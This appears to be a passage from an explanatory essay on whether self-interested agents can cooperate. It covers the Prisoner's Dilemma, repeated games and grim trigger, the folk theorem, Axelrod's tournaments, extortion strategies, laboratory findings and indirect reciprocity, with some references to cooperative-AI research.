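# Whether self-interested agents can cooperate without caring about one another

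## Self-interest, cooperation and concern for others

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. One of its oldest problems is cooperation between agents who care only about their own goals. Two farmers would both bring in more corn if each helped with the other's harvest, and two states would both save money if each scrapped some of its weapons. But each farmer would do even better by accepting help and not returning it, and each state would do even better by keeping its weapons while the other disarms. People often overcome such problems because they are fond of one another or think cheating is wrong. Game theorists study how far agents could cooperate without either motive. They have found that agents can do so by dealing repeatedly with the same partner, protecting their reputations, signing binding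 contracts or joining coalitions, each of which works only under certain conditions. Whether this kind of cooperation helps people too weak to insist on it is a separate question.

Philosophers considered this question long before game theory existed. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon presents justice as a compromise. People would most like to wrong others and get away with it, but they most fear being wronged with no means of redress, so they agree not to wrong one another. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), was more pessimistic about such a pact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates his reasoning with two neighbours who agree to help build each other's houses. Once the first house is built, its owner can save labour by breaking the agreement. The other neighbour would then have no house and a motive to seize the finished one, which gives the owner a motive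 to attack first, which the other can foresee. Even if neither is wicked, suspicion that the other might cheat is enough to start this conflict. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign who punishes anyone who breaks a promise. David Hume, in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), argued instead that people keep promises because they will need others' trust for the next bargain.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

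The standard model of the problem is a game in which two parties each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit illustrated the game with two soldiers manning mortars at a mountain pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives her example with these payoffs. If both stay, they stop the enemy but almost surely get hurt (2 each). If both flee, the enemy takes the pass and captures them (1 each). If only one flees, he has just enough time to escape (3), and the other dies holding the position (0).

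If a soldier's comrade stays, staying is worth 2 to the soldier and fleeing 3. If the comrade flees, staying is worth 0 and fleeing 1. Fleeing is better by one unit in both cases, so he does not have to guess what the other will do. Game theorists say that defecting, here fleeing, strictly dominates cooperating. The same reasoning holds for the comrade, so both flee and get 1 each, although both would have got 2 by staying. A promise to stay does not help by itself, because it does not change the payoffs.

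*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares language models in games of this type, expresses the same numbers as a loss of 1 to the party that cooperates and a gain of 2 to the other. Both gain overall if both cooperate, but neither gains anything from its own cooperation.

In a social dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest example. Social dilemmas with many parties include sharing fishing grounds, paying taxes and maintaining anything that people can use without paying.

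A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing its strategy alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a party that switches to cooperating alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, since a party that switches to defecting alone rises from 2 to 3. An equilibrium can be stable yet bad for everyone in it, because it only has to withstand changes by one party at a time. The two soldiers, for example, would both gain if they abandoned mutual defection together.

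In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, an American institute for military research, persuaded two colleagues to play the prisoner's dilemma against each other a hundred times. They wanted to see whether players would learn to reach the equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they seem to have regarded the game as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. Their colleagues did not settle into constant defection. Nash, who commented on a draft, replied that this showed nothing about what would be rational in a single round. He pointed out that a hundred rounds between the same two people make a different game, and that if nobody knows which round will be the last, even fully rational players can keep cooperating. Much of the later theory of cooperation developed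 from that remark. Albert Tucker added the story of two suspects and a prosecutor later, for an audience of psychologists.

### What self-interest means

The numbers in the table stand for whatever a party is trying to bring about. Since the economist Paul Samuelson redefined the term in 1938, many theorists have used an agent's "utility" to mean whatever the agent consistently acts to make more likely. That need not involve pleasure or money, and the agent can be a firm, a country or a bee as well as a person. A self-interested agent is one whose payoff gives no weight to how the other parties fare. It can have any other goal, so it need not be greedy. Nor is it malicious, because a malicious agent gives the others' welfare a negative weight and would give up something to see them do worse.

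Agents with admirable goals can therefore face the dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two charitable funds, each with its last $10,000 to give away. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, whichever fund pays. Each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar and doesn't care about the other's town. If both give to the climate, each gains 40,000 units. If one switches to its own streets while the other stays with the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. If both switch, each gets 30,000. Each fund does better by switching, whatever the other does, so both end up with less than if they had both given to the climate. Counted in tens of thousands, the payoffs are 5, 4, 3 and 2, which are those in the table above with 2 added to each.

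The goals do not have to differ by much, either. In another of Conitzer and Oesterheld's examples, two AI agents each supply one part of a service, at a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole, plus a bonus of 4 for supplying the worse part, which the two split if they tie. If both start at 7, either agent gains by dropping to 6. The other then does best by dropping to 5, and this continues until both reach 0, which is the only equilibrium. With a longer quality scale, the bonus can be arbitrarily small relative to what is at stake, and both agents still end up at the lowest quality.

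If the parties do care about each other, the payoffs have to reflect that, and the game may no longer be a dilemma. Suppose each party adds to its own payoff the other's payoff multiplied by some weight *w*. Cooperating still takes 1 unit from the giver, but the 2 units the other party receives are now worth 2*w* to the giver, so cooperating is the better move whenever *w* is above one half. Two such parties will both cooperate without contracts or police. If *w* is positive but below one half, they care about each other but still defect, so a little goodwill is not enough to change what happens in a single round, although it may matter in games with other payoffs.

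Starting from *w* = 0 appeals to people who design institutions because the result does not depend on the participants' morals. Hobbes wanted a state that would work even with scoundrels in it. Researchers in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can reach mutually beneficial outcomes with one another and with people, took up the question for a similar reason. Software agents built by different companies and acting for different users will meet on platforms whose designers have little say over the agents' goals. Tewolde argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that such a designer cannot assume that every participant has received the same moral instructions, or that an instruction to sacrifice payoff will survive pressure to perform better. He uses the term "morality-agnostic" for mechanisms that put cooperation in each agent's own interest. These mechanisms change the conditions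 under which agents choose, such as whom an agent meets next or what that partner knows about its past, without changing the agents' goals.

### Different reasons for the same behaviour

A supplier that delivers sound parts to keep a customer is practicing instrumental cooperation, which means it cooperates only because, and only as long as, doing so serves its own payoff. Another supplier might deliver sound parts even to a customer it will never see again, because faulty ones would hurt people. That supplier may be acting from intrinsic concern, which means giving another's welfare weight in its own payoff regardless of what it gains. An observer will have trouble telling the two suppliers apart as long as the customer keeps coming back.

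People who study AI systems face this difficulty in practice. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, imagine a language model that gives up credits it could have kept so that other models receive more. The giver may care about the others, but it may also expect a favour in return, or the recipients may have similar goals, so that giving them credits advances the giver's goals too. One test Perrault and Wilder propose is to vary whether the recipient will learn of the gift. If the model gives less when the recipient will never know, some of its giving was instrumental, provided that secrecy changed nothing else about how it regards the recipient. The motive affects what the agent will do in other situations. If a copy's reward is opposed to its own, an agent that helps copies of itself out of concern for the group should keep helping, while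 one that helps because copies share its goals should stop.

Some joint behaviour requires neither concern for others nor a clever mechanism, because the parties' interests already agree. When drivers coordinate by all keeping to the right, each has to know what the others will do, but nobody is tempted to switch to the left. Such arrangements can be hard to start, but they sustain themselves once they exist. This is why philosophers such as Cristina Bicchieri describe social norms as turning dilemmas into coordination problems. If enough people expect cooperation and are ready to sanction those who don't cooperate, defecting is no longer attractive.

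Relatives and copies are a special case. An animal that helps a sibling promotes genes that the two share, so natural selection can favour the help even when the animal itself gets nothing back. Copies may have a reason to cooperate because their decisions are correlated. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider an AI system playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against another that came out of the same training on the same data. The system might reason that the other will very probably choose as it does, so the realistic outcomes are 2 each if it cooperates and 1 each if it defects, and therefore cooperate. Evidential decision theory supports this, because it evaluates an act by what one should expect to happen if one performs it. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about, and it recommends defecting because one system's choice does not cause the other's. Philosophers have argued over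 which theory is right since 1969. Even if evidential decision theory is right, the argument for cooperating depends on the similarity, so it gives an agent little reason to cooperate with a stranger who reasons differently. Cooperation is harder to explain between strangers with independent goals and independent decisions, and theorists developed accounts of repetition, reputation and contracts to address that case.

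### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Claims that self-interested agents "can cooperate" often conflate whether cooperation can be an equilibrium, whether agents will actually reach it, and whom the cooperation protects.

Two shops on the same street sell the same goods and set their prices every morning. Charging a high price is cooperating, charging a low one is defecting, and each day's trade has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If they traded for only one day, both would charge the low price. But the shops will be neighbours for a long time, and each could adopt the policy of charging the high price until the other undercuts it, and the low price from then on. Undercutting then brings a shop 3 instead of 2 for one day, and 1 instead of 2 every day after. If the shops expect enough such days, neither gains by departing from the policy, so the high price is an equilibrium.

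So the answer to the first question is yes, but the shops may not cooperate. Charging the low price every day, whatever the neighbour does, is also an equilibrium, because a shop that raises its price alone earns 0 instead of 1. The payoffs do not determine which of the two equilibria will occur, and repeated games generally have many others. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms end up in mutual defection when they play repeated games against each other. People in laboratory versions of the one-shot game tend to cooperate at first, as if it were one round in a longer relationship, and then drift towards defection as they gain experience. Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, reputation, delegation to a mediator and contracts can each create an equilibrium at any outcome that all parties prefer to an existing equilibrium. However, the language models they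 tested cooperated far more often with some of these mechanisms than with others.

If the shops do manage to cooperate, their customers pay the high price every day, and the more stable the cooperation is, the longer they pay it. Competition law exists partly to keep sellers from escaping their dilemma by cooperating, and Conitzer and Oesterheld mention pricing algorithms as a case where people should want AI systems *not* to cooperate. The table omits the customers' losses because the customers are not players in the game.

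Self-interested parties can also cooperate on unequal terms. In a 1954 lecture, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite analysed a game in which two men, Luke and Matthew, compete for shares of a limited resource. Open conflict is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, so Matthew can threaten to break off negotiations more credibly than Luke can. Three of the best-known formal rules for dividing the gains from agreement give Matthew the larger share. Both men still have good reason to accept, in the sense that they do better than they would by fighting.

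Punishment does much to keep cooperation stable, but it too can work regardless of who benefits. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson found that a group can sustain cooperation if enough of its members are willing to punish rule-breakers. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same willingness can stabilise almost any rule, including harmful ones such as codes of honour that keep feuds going by obliging families to avenge every slight.

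## Repeated dealings between the same parties

Game theorists call the two shops' policy grim trigger. A party that plays it cooperates until someone defects, and then defects for good. Tit-for-tat is milder. A party that plays it also starts by cooperating, but then copies its partner's previous move, so a partner that goes back to cooperating gets cooperation in return. Both are forms of direct reciprocity, in which a party responds to how its partner has treated it. A party can follow either without caring about its partner, as long as it expects to lose more later by defecting than it gains now.

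### How likely the next round has to be

How much a party stands to lose later depends on the continuation probability, δ, which is the chance of another round. Equivalently, δ is the weight an agent gives the next round relative to this one. A payoff of 2 is worth 2δ today if it comes in the next round, 2δ² if it comes in the round after that, and so on.

Suppose shop B plays grim trigger. If shop A cooperates throughout, it can expect a total of

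2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If A defects in the first round, it gets 3 once. B then defects for good, and the best A can do is to defect as well and get 1 in every later round, for a total of

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is what a party gains in the round when it defects. The denominator is the gap between the payoff for defecting on a cooperator (3) and the punishment payoff (1), which a party gets in each round after the others stop cooperating with it. A larger temptation raises the threshold and a harsher punishment lowers it. If the punishment payoff were 2, the threshold would be 1 and no continuation probability below 1 would be enough, which is why a dominant party is hard to hold to a bargain. When the punishment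 payoff is 1, A gains 1 by defecting and loses 1 in each later round. At δ = 1/2 it can expect exactly one later round, so its expected loss equals its gain.

Tit-for-tat has the same threshold with these payoffs, but its threat is less believable. Suppose both shops play it and B defects once. A must then defect in the next round, B in the round after, and so on, so each shop's payoff alternates between 3 and 0. If A let the first defection pass, both would return to 2 per round, and A prefers this whenever δ is above one half. Theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if the parties would still want to follow their strategies after any history, including one that calls for punishment. Two tit-for-tat players generally fail this test, but two grim-trigger players pass it because once both are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

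### A known last round

Now suppose both shops know that their leases end after a hundred days. On the last day, charging the low price can't hurt future profits, so both charge it. Both know this on day 99, and nothing they do that day can change it, so they charge the low price then too. The same reasoning applies to day 98 and every day before it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that the only equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds is for both players to defect in every round.

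The argument relies on each party being certain of the other's payoffs and rationality, and a little doubt can defeat it. Suppose each party thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will play grim trigger no matter what. With *n* rounds left, a party that cooperates until the other defects gets 2*n* if the other does. Otherwise it gets, at worst, 0 in one round and 1 in each of the others. A party that defects now gets at most 3 in this round and 1 in each of the others. Putting these payoffs into Fudenberg and Maskin's proof shows that cooperating is better whenever *n* is at least 300. In a game of ten thousand rounds, two self-interested parties can therefore cooperate for at least the first 9,700.

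People in laboratories behave roughly as this would suggest. The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016, published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2018) reports that cooperation always falls close to zero in the last round of games of known length, but shows no such drop when a random draw decides after each round whether the game continues. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó 2005) also reports that people cooperated more in games with a random ending than in games of fixed length, though both lasted equally long on average.

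### Mistakes and poor information

So far we have assumed that each party can see what the other did and that nobody defects by accident. Tit-for-tat works poorly when accidents happen. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, their payoffs start alternating between 3 and 0 until there is a second mistake, which can either restore cooperation or lead both to defect until a third. If each player's mistakes are random, the pair spends equal time in all four cells of the payoff table in the long run. Each then averages 1.5, the same as if they had chosen their moves by tossing coins, however rare the mistakes are. Grim trigger is even more fragile, because a single mistake ends cooperation for good.

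Poor information also makes cooperation harder. The economist George Stigler described sellers who agree on a price but can offer secret discounts. A seller whose sales drop can't tell whether a rival has cheated or customers are simply buying less. If it ignores the drop, rivals can safely undercut it, but if it retaliates, it will sometimes punish a rival that has kept to the agreement. The sellers have to accept some of these mistaken punishments, because otherwise nothing would deter cheating.

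People still cooperate fairly often when their information is imperfect, as long as it is mostly right. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama in which each player received only a private and sometimes false signal of the other's choice. Players cooperated in 78% of first-round choices when the signal was right 90% of the time, and in 44% when it was right 60% of the time. The lower figure is about the rate Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect if the players had met only once.

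Players also change their strategies when accidents are possible. In an experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, a computer reversed each choice with probability one eighth, so two grim-trigger players could expect their first accident after about four rounds. Many participants waited for two or three defections before retaliating, or returned to cooperating after punishing for a while. These lenient or forgiving strategies accounted for about 74% of play, compared with 47% when there were no accidents.

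### The folk theorem

The folk theorem is the general result about the many equilibria of repeated games. It got its name because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone published one. The theorem uses a party's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, since the worst a partner can do is defect.

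Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, in an infinitely repeated game between two parties, a subgame perfect equilibrium can produce any pair of average payoffs that some mixture of the game's outcomes could achieve and that gives each party strictly more than its minimax payoff. This holds for every δ between some threshold and 1, where the threshold is below 1 and may depend on the pair of payoffs. The parties follow a plan that produces those payoffs, and may use a public lottery to coordinate. If either departs from the plan, each holds the other to its minimax payoff for a set number of rounds, and then both return to the plan. If either departs during the punishment, the punishment restarts.

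With three or more parties, the theorem also requires the set of payoffs above the minimax level to have as many dimensions as there are parties. Roughly, it must be possible to reward one party without rewarding the others equally, because punishing others can lower a party's own payoff, and punishers may need a reward. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players each choose one of two options, and each gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Two of them could hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they would also get 0. No equilibrium of the repeated game gives any player an average below 1/4.

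In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem allows full cooperation at 2 each, but permanent defection at 1 each is still an equilibrium whatever δ is. The theorem also allows very unequal bargains. Suppose a public lottery picks a share *p* of rounds in which A defects while B cooperates (3 for A and 0 for B), and both cooperate in the other rounds (2 each). A then averages 2 + *p* and B averages 2 − 2*p*. If *p* is just under one half, A gets nearly 2.5 and B gets barely more than 1. B complies because A would otherwise defect forever, leaving B with 1 per round.

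The worse the bargain is for B, the more patient B has to be to keep it. Let *v* be B's average payoff. By refusing to cooperate in any one round, B gains 1 immediately and loses *v* − 1 in each later round, and it can expect δ/(1 − δ) later rounds. B therefore keeps to the bargain if δ ≥ 1/*v*. For an equal split, *v* is 2 and the threshold is the familiar one half. If B gets only 1.25, the threshold is 0.8, and if B gets 1.02, it is about 0.98. The additional bargains that a longer future makes possible are therefore the more unequal ones.

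Dal Bó and Fréchette quote later work in which Fudenberg and Maskin themselves called the theory of repeated games "somewhat disappointing" because it has too many equilibria to make sharp predictions.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments, both reported in 1980, to find out which strategies do well in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For the first, 14 game theorists submitted strategies for a game with a fixed number of rounds. The second had 62 entries, some from readers of computer magazines, and used a random ending with δ = 0.99654, which means about 290 rounds on average. Tit-for-tat, entered by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both times. Axelrod concluded that a good strategy is never the first to defect, retaliates promptly and then forgives.

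Later work has made this conclusion look less general. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, because it defects only after its partner has. It won by doing well with other cooperative strategies, so its rank depended on which strategies people entered. The tournaments also had no accidental defections, which tit-for-tat handles badly. In computer simulations that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1993, a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift did better. A player using it repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. Dal Bó and Fréchette add that a strategy's success in a tournament is only weak evidence of what people do. Hardly anyone in the experiments they survey played win-stay, lose-shift.

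### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. With an extortionate strategy, the player can guarantee itself a multiple of its partner's gains.

With the payoffs used here, a simple extortioner always answers defection with defection, but answers cooperation with cooperation only four times out of five. If the partner cooperates in a share *y* of the rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 0.8*y* of them. Each party gets 1 when both defect, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Over a long match, the extortioner therefore averages 1 − 0.8*y* + 2*y*, or 1 + 1.2*y*, and the partner averages 1 − *y* + 1.6*y*, or 1 + 0.6*y*. Whatever the partner does, the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is twice the partner's.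 The partner still does best by always cooperating, which gives it 1.6 and the extortioner 2.2.

Extortion does poorly when higher-earning strategies spread through a population, as in models of evolution. Two extortioners each cooperate only 80% as often as the other, so cooperation between them dies out and both end up with 1. The same happens when an extortioner meets a tit-for-tat player, whereas two tit-for-tat players get 2 each. A few extortioners in a population of tit-for-tat players therefore earn about half as much as everyone else.

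Extortioners do better among parties that always cooperate, earning 2.2 against them while the cooperators earn 2 with one another, but they cannot take over there either. If everyone were an extortioner, each would earn 1, and a newcomer who always cooperated would earn 1.6. In a population of only these two types, both earn the same when a quarter are extortioners. Extortion is more promising for a single party that rarely meets others like itself and whose partners adapt to it. Even then, a partner may hold out in the hope that the extortioner will give in first, since in each round without cooperation the partner loses 0.6 and the extortioner loses 1.2.

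### How people play repeated games

Early experiments suggested that repetition has little effect on whether people cooperate. When Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 in 1978, first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36%. But their subjects played a single repeated game at each δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 later papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices, in which people played many repeated games, usually with a new partner each time. They used these data to estimate first-round cooperation under Roth and Murnighan's payoffs. Those payoffs are more favourable to cooperation than the ones used here, with a threshold for δ of one third.

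| Repeated games played, including this one | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| 7 | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| 15 | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Players hardly respond to δ at first, but they respond strongly once they have experience. They learn to cooperate when the interaction is likely to last long and to defect when it is likely to end soon.

Payoffs also affect cooperation. By the fifteenth game, 53% of people cooperated in the first round if cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 17% if it could not. The 53% is an average, and results differed widely between experiments. In one, where players gained little by defecting and lost little by cooperating alone, 86% cooperated by the seventh game. In another, players who cooperated alone lost eight times as much as in the payoff table used here, and almost nobody cooperated. Cooperation could be an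 equilibrium in both, because the condition for equilibrium does not include the loss from cooperating alone.

That loss matters to anyone who is unsure what the partner will do. Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect. If we drop the common factor 1/(1 − δ), playing grim trigger is worth 2 against the first kind of partner and δ against the second. Always defecting is worth 3 − 2δ against the first and 1 against the second. Grim trigger is the better choice if 2 + δ ≥ 4 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 2/3, in which case economists call cooperation risk dominant. More generally, with these payoffs a player should choose grim trigger only if the
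 partner seems likely to play it with a probability of at least (1 − δ)/δ. This is one third when δ is 0.75 and one ninth when δ is 0.9. In the experiment where almost nobody cooperated, a player had to be 80% sure.

Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperate about as rarely as in a one-shot game. Risk dominance isn't sufficient either, and cooperation becomes common only when it is the better choice even for a player who seriously doubts that the partner will cooperate. Experience affects those doubts, as people were 12 percentage points more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they were now usually facing someone else. If uncertainty about the partner is the obstacle, talking beforehand should change the conditions for cooperation. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated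 games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives a separate threshold for players who can talk, which was useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory.

Most people's play fits one of three strategies: always defecting, grim trigger or tit-for-tat. One experiment in the survey used payoffs equivalent to those in this section, with δ = 0.75. An estimated 40% of its subjects played tit-for-tat, 21% played grim trigger and 30% always defected. When the experimenters doubled both the gain from defecting and the loss from cooperating alone, 64% always defected.

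Simple learning programs tend towards mutual defection, but *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) locates a boundary between games in which they mostly learn to defect and games that favour cooperation. The programs in its simulations remember one round and learn by trial and error. Its reanalysis of the laboratory data suggests that people learn to cooperate under similar conditions, although the experiments cover only a narrow range of payoffs.

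### Whether self-interest explains the results

Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that people in repeated games cooperate mainly for strategic reasons. When cooperation could be an equilibrium, people who gave more money to a stranger in a separate task were no more likely to cooperate. In another experiment, subjects could make their choice depend on whether the round was the last, and they were more likely to defect if it was.

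Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, give reason to doubt that the prospect of future dealings fully explains cooperation in repeated games. They first asked people whether they would cooperate in a one-shot game if the other player had already cooperated. They classed those who said yes as prosocial and the rest as selfish, put them into separate groups, and told them how the groups had been formed. Each group then played twenty repeated games with δ = 0.6, slightly below the threshold of 0.67 for that experiment's payoffs. Prosocial groups cooperated 72% of the time and selfish groups 18%. With δ above the threshold, the figures were 85% and 40%.

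These results can be reconciled with the earlier ones, because a prosocial person who expects to meet selfish partners may defect too. Kindness and cooperation therefore need not go together in groups that mix the two types. The test does not show exactly why the prosocial players cooperated, since someone may return cooperation out of respect for a norm without caring about the partner. But with repetition alone, the selfish groups reached less than half of the possible cooperation, even when theory allowed all of it.

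Part of the shortfall may come from poor reasoning. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play against a computer and told them that it used grim trigger. Subjects therefore knew their partner's strategy and had no other person to be kind to. The best policy was to cooperate throughout if δ was above 0.5 and to defect throughout if it was below. Only 1 to 3% of subjects followed this policy in every game. In one student sample, first-round cooperation rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, so people roughly understood the incentives. But across the three samples, 40 to 54% cooperated at least once after setting off the computer's permanent defection, when cooperating could only lose them money. Many also cooperated at first and then defected when they guessed that the game was about to end, although the chance of its ending was the same in every round.

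*Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025) repeated an earlier study with enough subjects to have a 99% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones, and confirmed all its findings. More intelligent players were no more likely to cooperate in the first round, but they were more likely to make their cooperation depend on their partner's, and made fewer mistakes in carrying out their strategies.

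### Partners who can leave

Grim trigger also works only if a defector has to stay and take the punishment. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) studies a large population in which anyone can leave after any round and start again with a stranger who knows nothing of their past. If everyone else cooperates from the first round, a party can defect, leave and do the same to the next partner, collecting 3 every time.

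Partners can prevent this by making the start of each relationship less rewarding. Suppose every new pair defects for two rounds before cooperating. With the payoffs used here, a party that defects in the third round and then moves on gets 1, 1 and 3 with each partner, an average of about 1.67 per round, whereas one that stays and cooperates gets 2 in every round after the second. If the parties are patient enough, staying is better. The drawback is that even parties who never meant to cheat have to go through the unproductive opening with each new partner.

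## Reputation among changing partners

A defector gains little by leaving a partner if the next partner has already heard about the defection. An agent may therefore have reason to cooperate even with someone it will never meet again, because others will hear how it behaved. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity, and *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes it as building on a group's collective memories. Indirect reciprocity works only if enough people learn what someone did, judge it roughly alike and find it worthwhile to respond.

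### How many people need to know

Theorists usually study indirect reciprocity with a donation game. In each round, one member of a population (the donor) meets another (the recipient) and decides whether to give up *c* so that the recipient gains a larger benefit *b*. If *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, and two players each act once as the other's donor, their payoffs are those of the familiar Prisoner's Dilemma minus 1.

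Suppose that donors help unless they know that the recipient is a defector, and that they know the recipient's record with probability *q*. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a party that helps gets *b* − *c*. A defector pays nothing and receives *b* only from donors who do not know its record, so it gets (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Helping is better if

*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which means *q* > *c*/*b*.

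Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund derived this condition in 1998, and *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* builds the same probability into a payoff table for any two-party dilemma. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, *q* must be above one half. At *q* = 0.4, a defector would average 1.2 and a helper 1. The threshold for δ between two fixed partners was also one half, but δ was the chance that a defector would have a later benefit to lose, while *q* is the chance that the next donor knows enough to withhold help.

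Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested the idea on Swiss students, using the same ratio of cost to benefit. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes their design, in which eight groups of ten students played under pseudonyms. Each student was a donor six times and a recipient six times. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and brought the recipient 4. The students knew that they would never meet the same person with the roles reversed, but donors could see all the recipient's earlier choices. Students who had been generous to others received money more often.

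### What counts as a good record

In Nowak and Sigmund's model, donors decide whether to help someone based on that person's image score, which rises by one each time the person helps and falls by one each time they refuse. A simpler version counts only the last act. Both ignore whom the person refused, so a donor who punishes a refusal can damage their own reputation. Suppose B has refused to help C, and A is now B's donor. If A refuses B, the next donor sees only that A refused someone, and may refuse A. If A helps B, B has lost nothing by refusing C. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, calls this the central dilemma of image scoring. A self-interested A who wants a good score should help everyone, whatever their record, but if all donors did so, a good score would bring no benefit.

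Accidental refusals make cooperation even harder to sustain. If donors copy the recipient's last act, a helper who meets a refuser becomes a refuser, and a refuser who meets a helper becomes a helper. On average, this leaves the share of helpers unchanged. But each accidental refusal lowers the share and nothing raises it again, so cooperation eventually dies out. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that several theorists have found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once such errors are possible.

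The remedy is to consider the recipient's reputation as well as whether the person helped. Under simple standing, people don't lose their good reputation for refusing to help someone with a bad one. Under stern judging, they also lose it if they do help such a person.

| What the donor did | Judging the last act alone | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped someone good | Good | Good | Good |
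| Refused someone good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped someone bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused someone bad | Bad | Good | Good |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that can work despite errors. They let a donor's new reputation depend on the act, the donor's old reputation and the recipient's reputation. Each can take two values, so there are eight situations to judge and 2⁸ = 256 ways of judging them. The decision to help can depend on both parties' reputations, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possibilities for each way of judging. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* reports that only eight of the resulting 4,096 norms sustain cooperation, and theorists call them the leading eight.

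Under all eight norms, helping a good person earns a good reputation and refusing to help one earns a bad reputation. A good person who refuses to help a bad one stays good, and a bad person can recover by helping a good one. The norms differ on how to judge someone who helps a bad person and how to judge a bad person who refuses to help another bad person. If errors are rare, a population that follows one of these norms cooperates almost all the time, and *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* notes that a single person who departs from the norm does strictly worse.

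People may not judge in quite this way. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked people to evaluate everyday scenarios and found that they withheld judgement on someone who refused to help a bad person. Yamamoto and colleagues see this as a departure from theory, which requires people to call such a refusal good. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because people who withhold judgement may simply be keeping their earlier opinion. They would then be following something like Staying, a norm that Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) propose in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*. Under Staying, a donor's reputation does not change when the recipient is bad, so a good donor who refuses a bad recipient remains good, as the leading eight require.

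A more serious difficulty is that people do not all have the same information. Suppose D saw B refuse C, but E did not. When A later refuses B, D thinks A was justified and E thinks A is now bad. If F then refuses A, D and E will disagree about F too. The leading eight work badly when information is private and unreliable, although *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* argues that graded scores can help where a division into good and bad fails.

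Donors can also avoid the dilemma of image scoring if they can choose whom to help. In Roberts's simulations, image scoring led to cycles of cooperation and defection when donors and recipients met at random. When donors could give to anyone in their group, they cooperated almost all the time, because they could pass over a defector and help someone else without damaging their own score.

### Who pays for punishment

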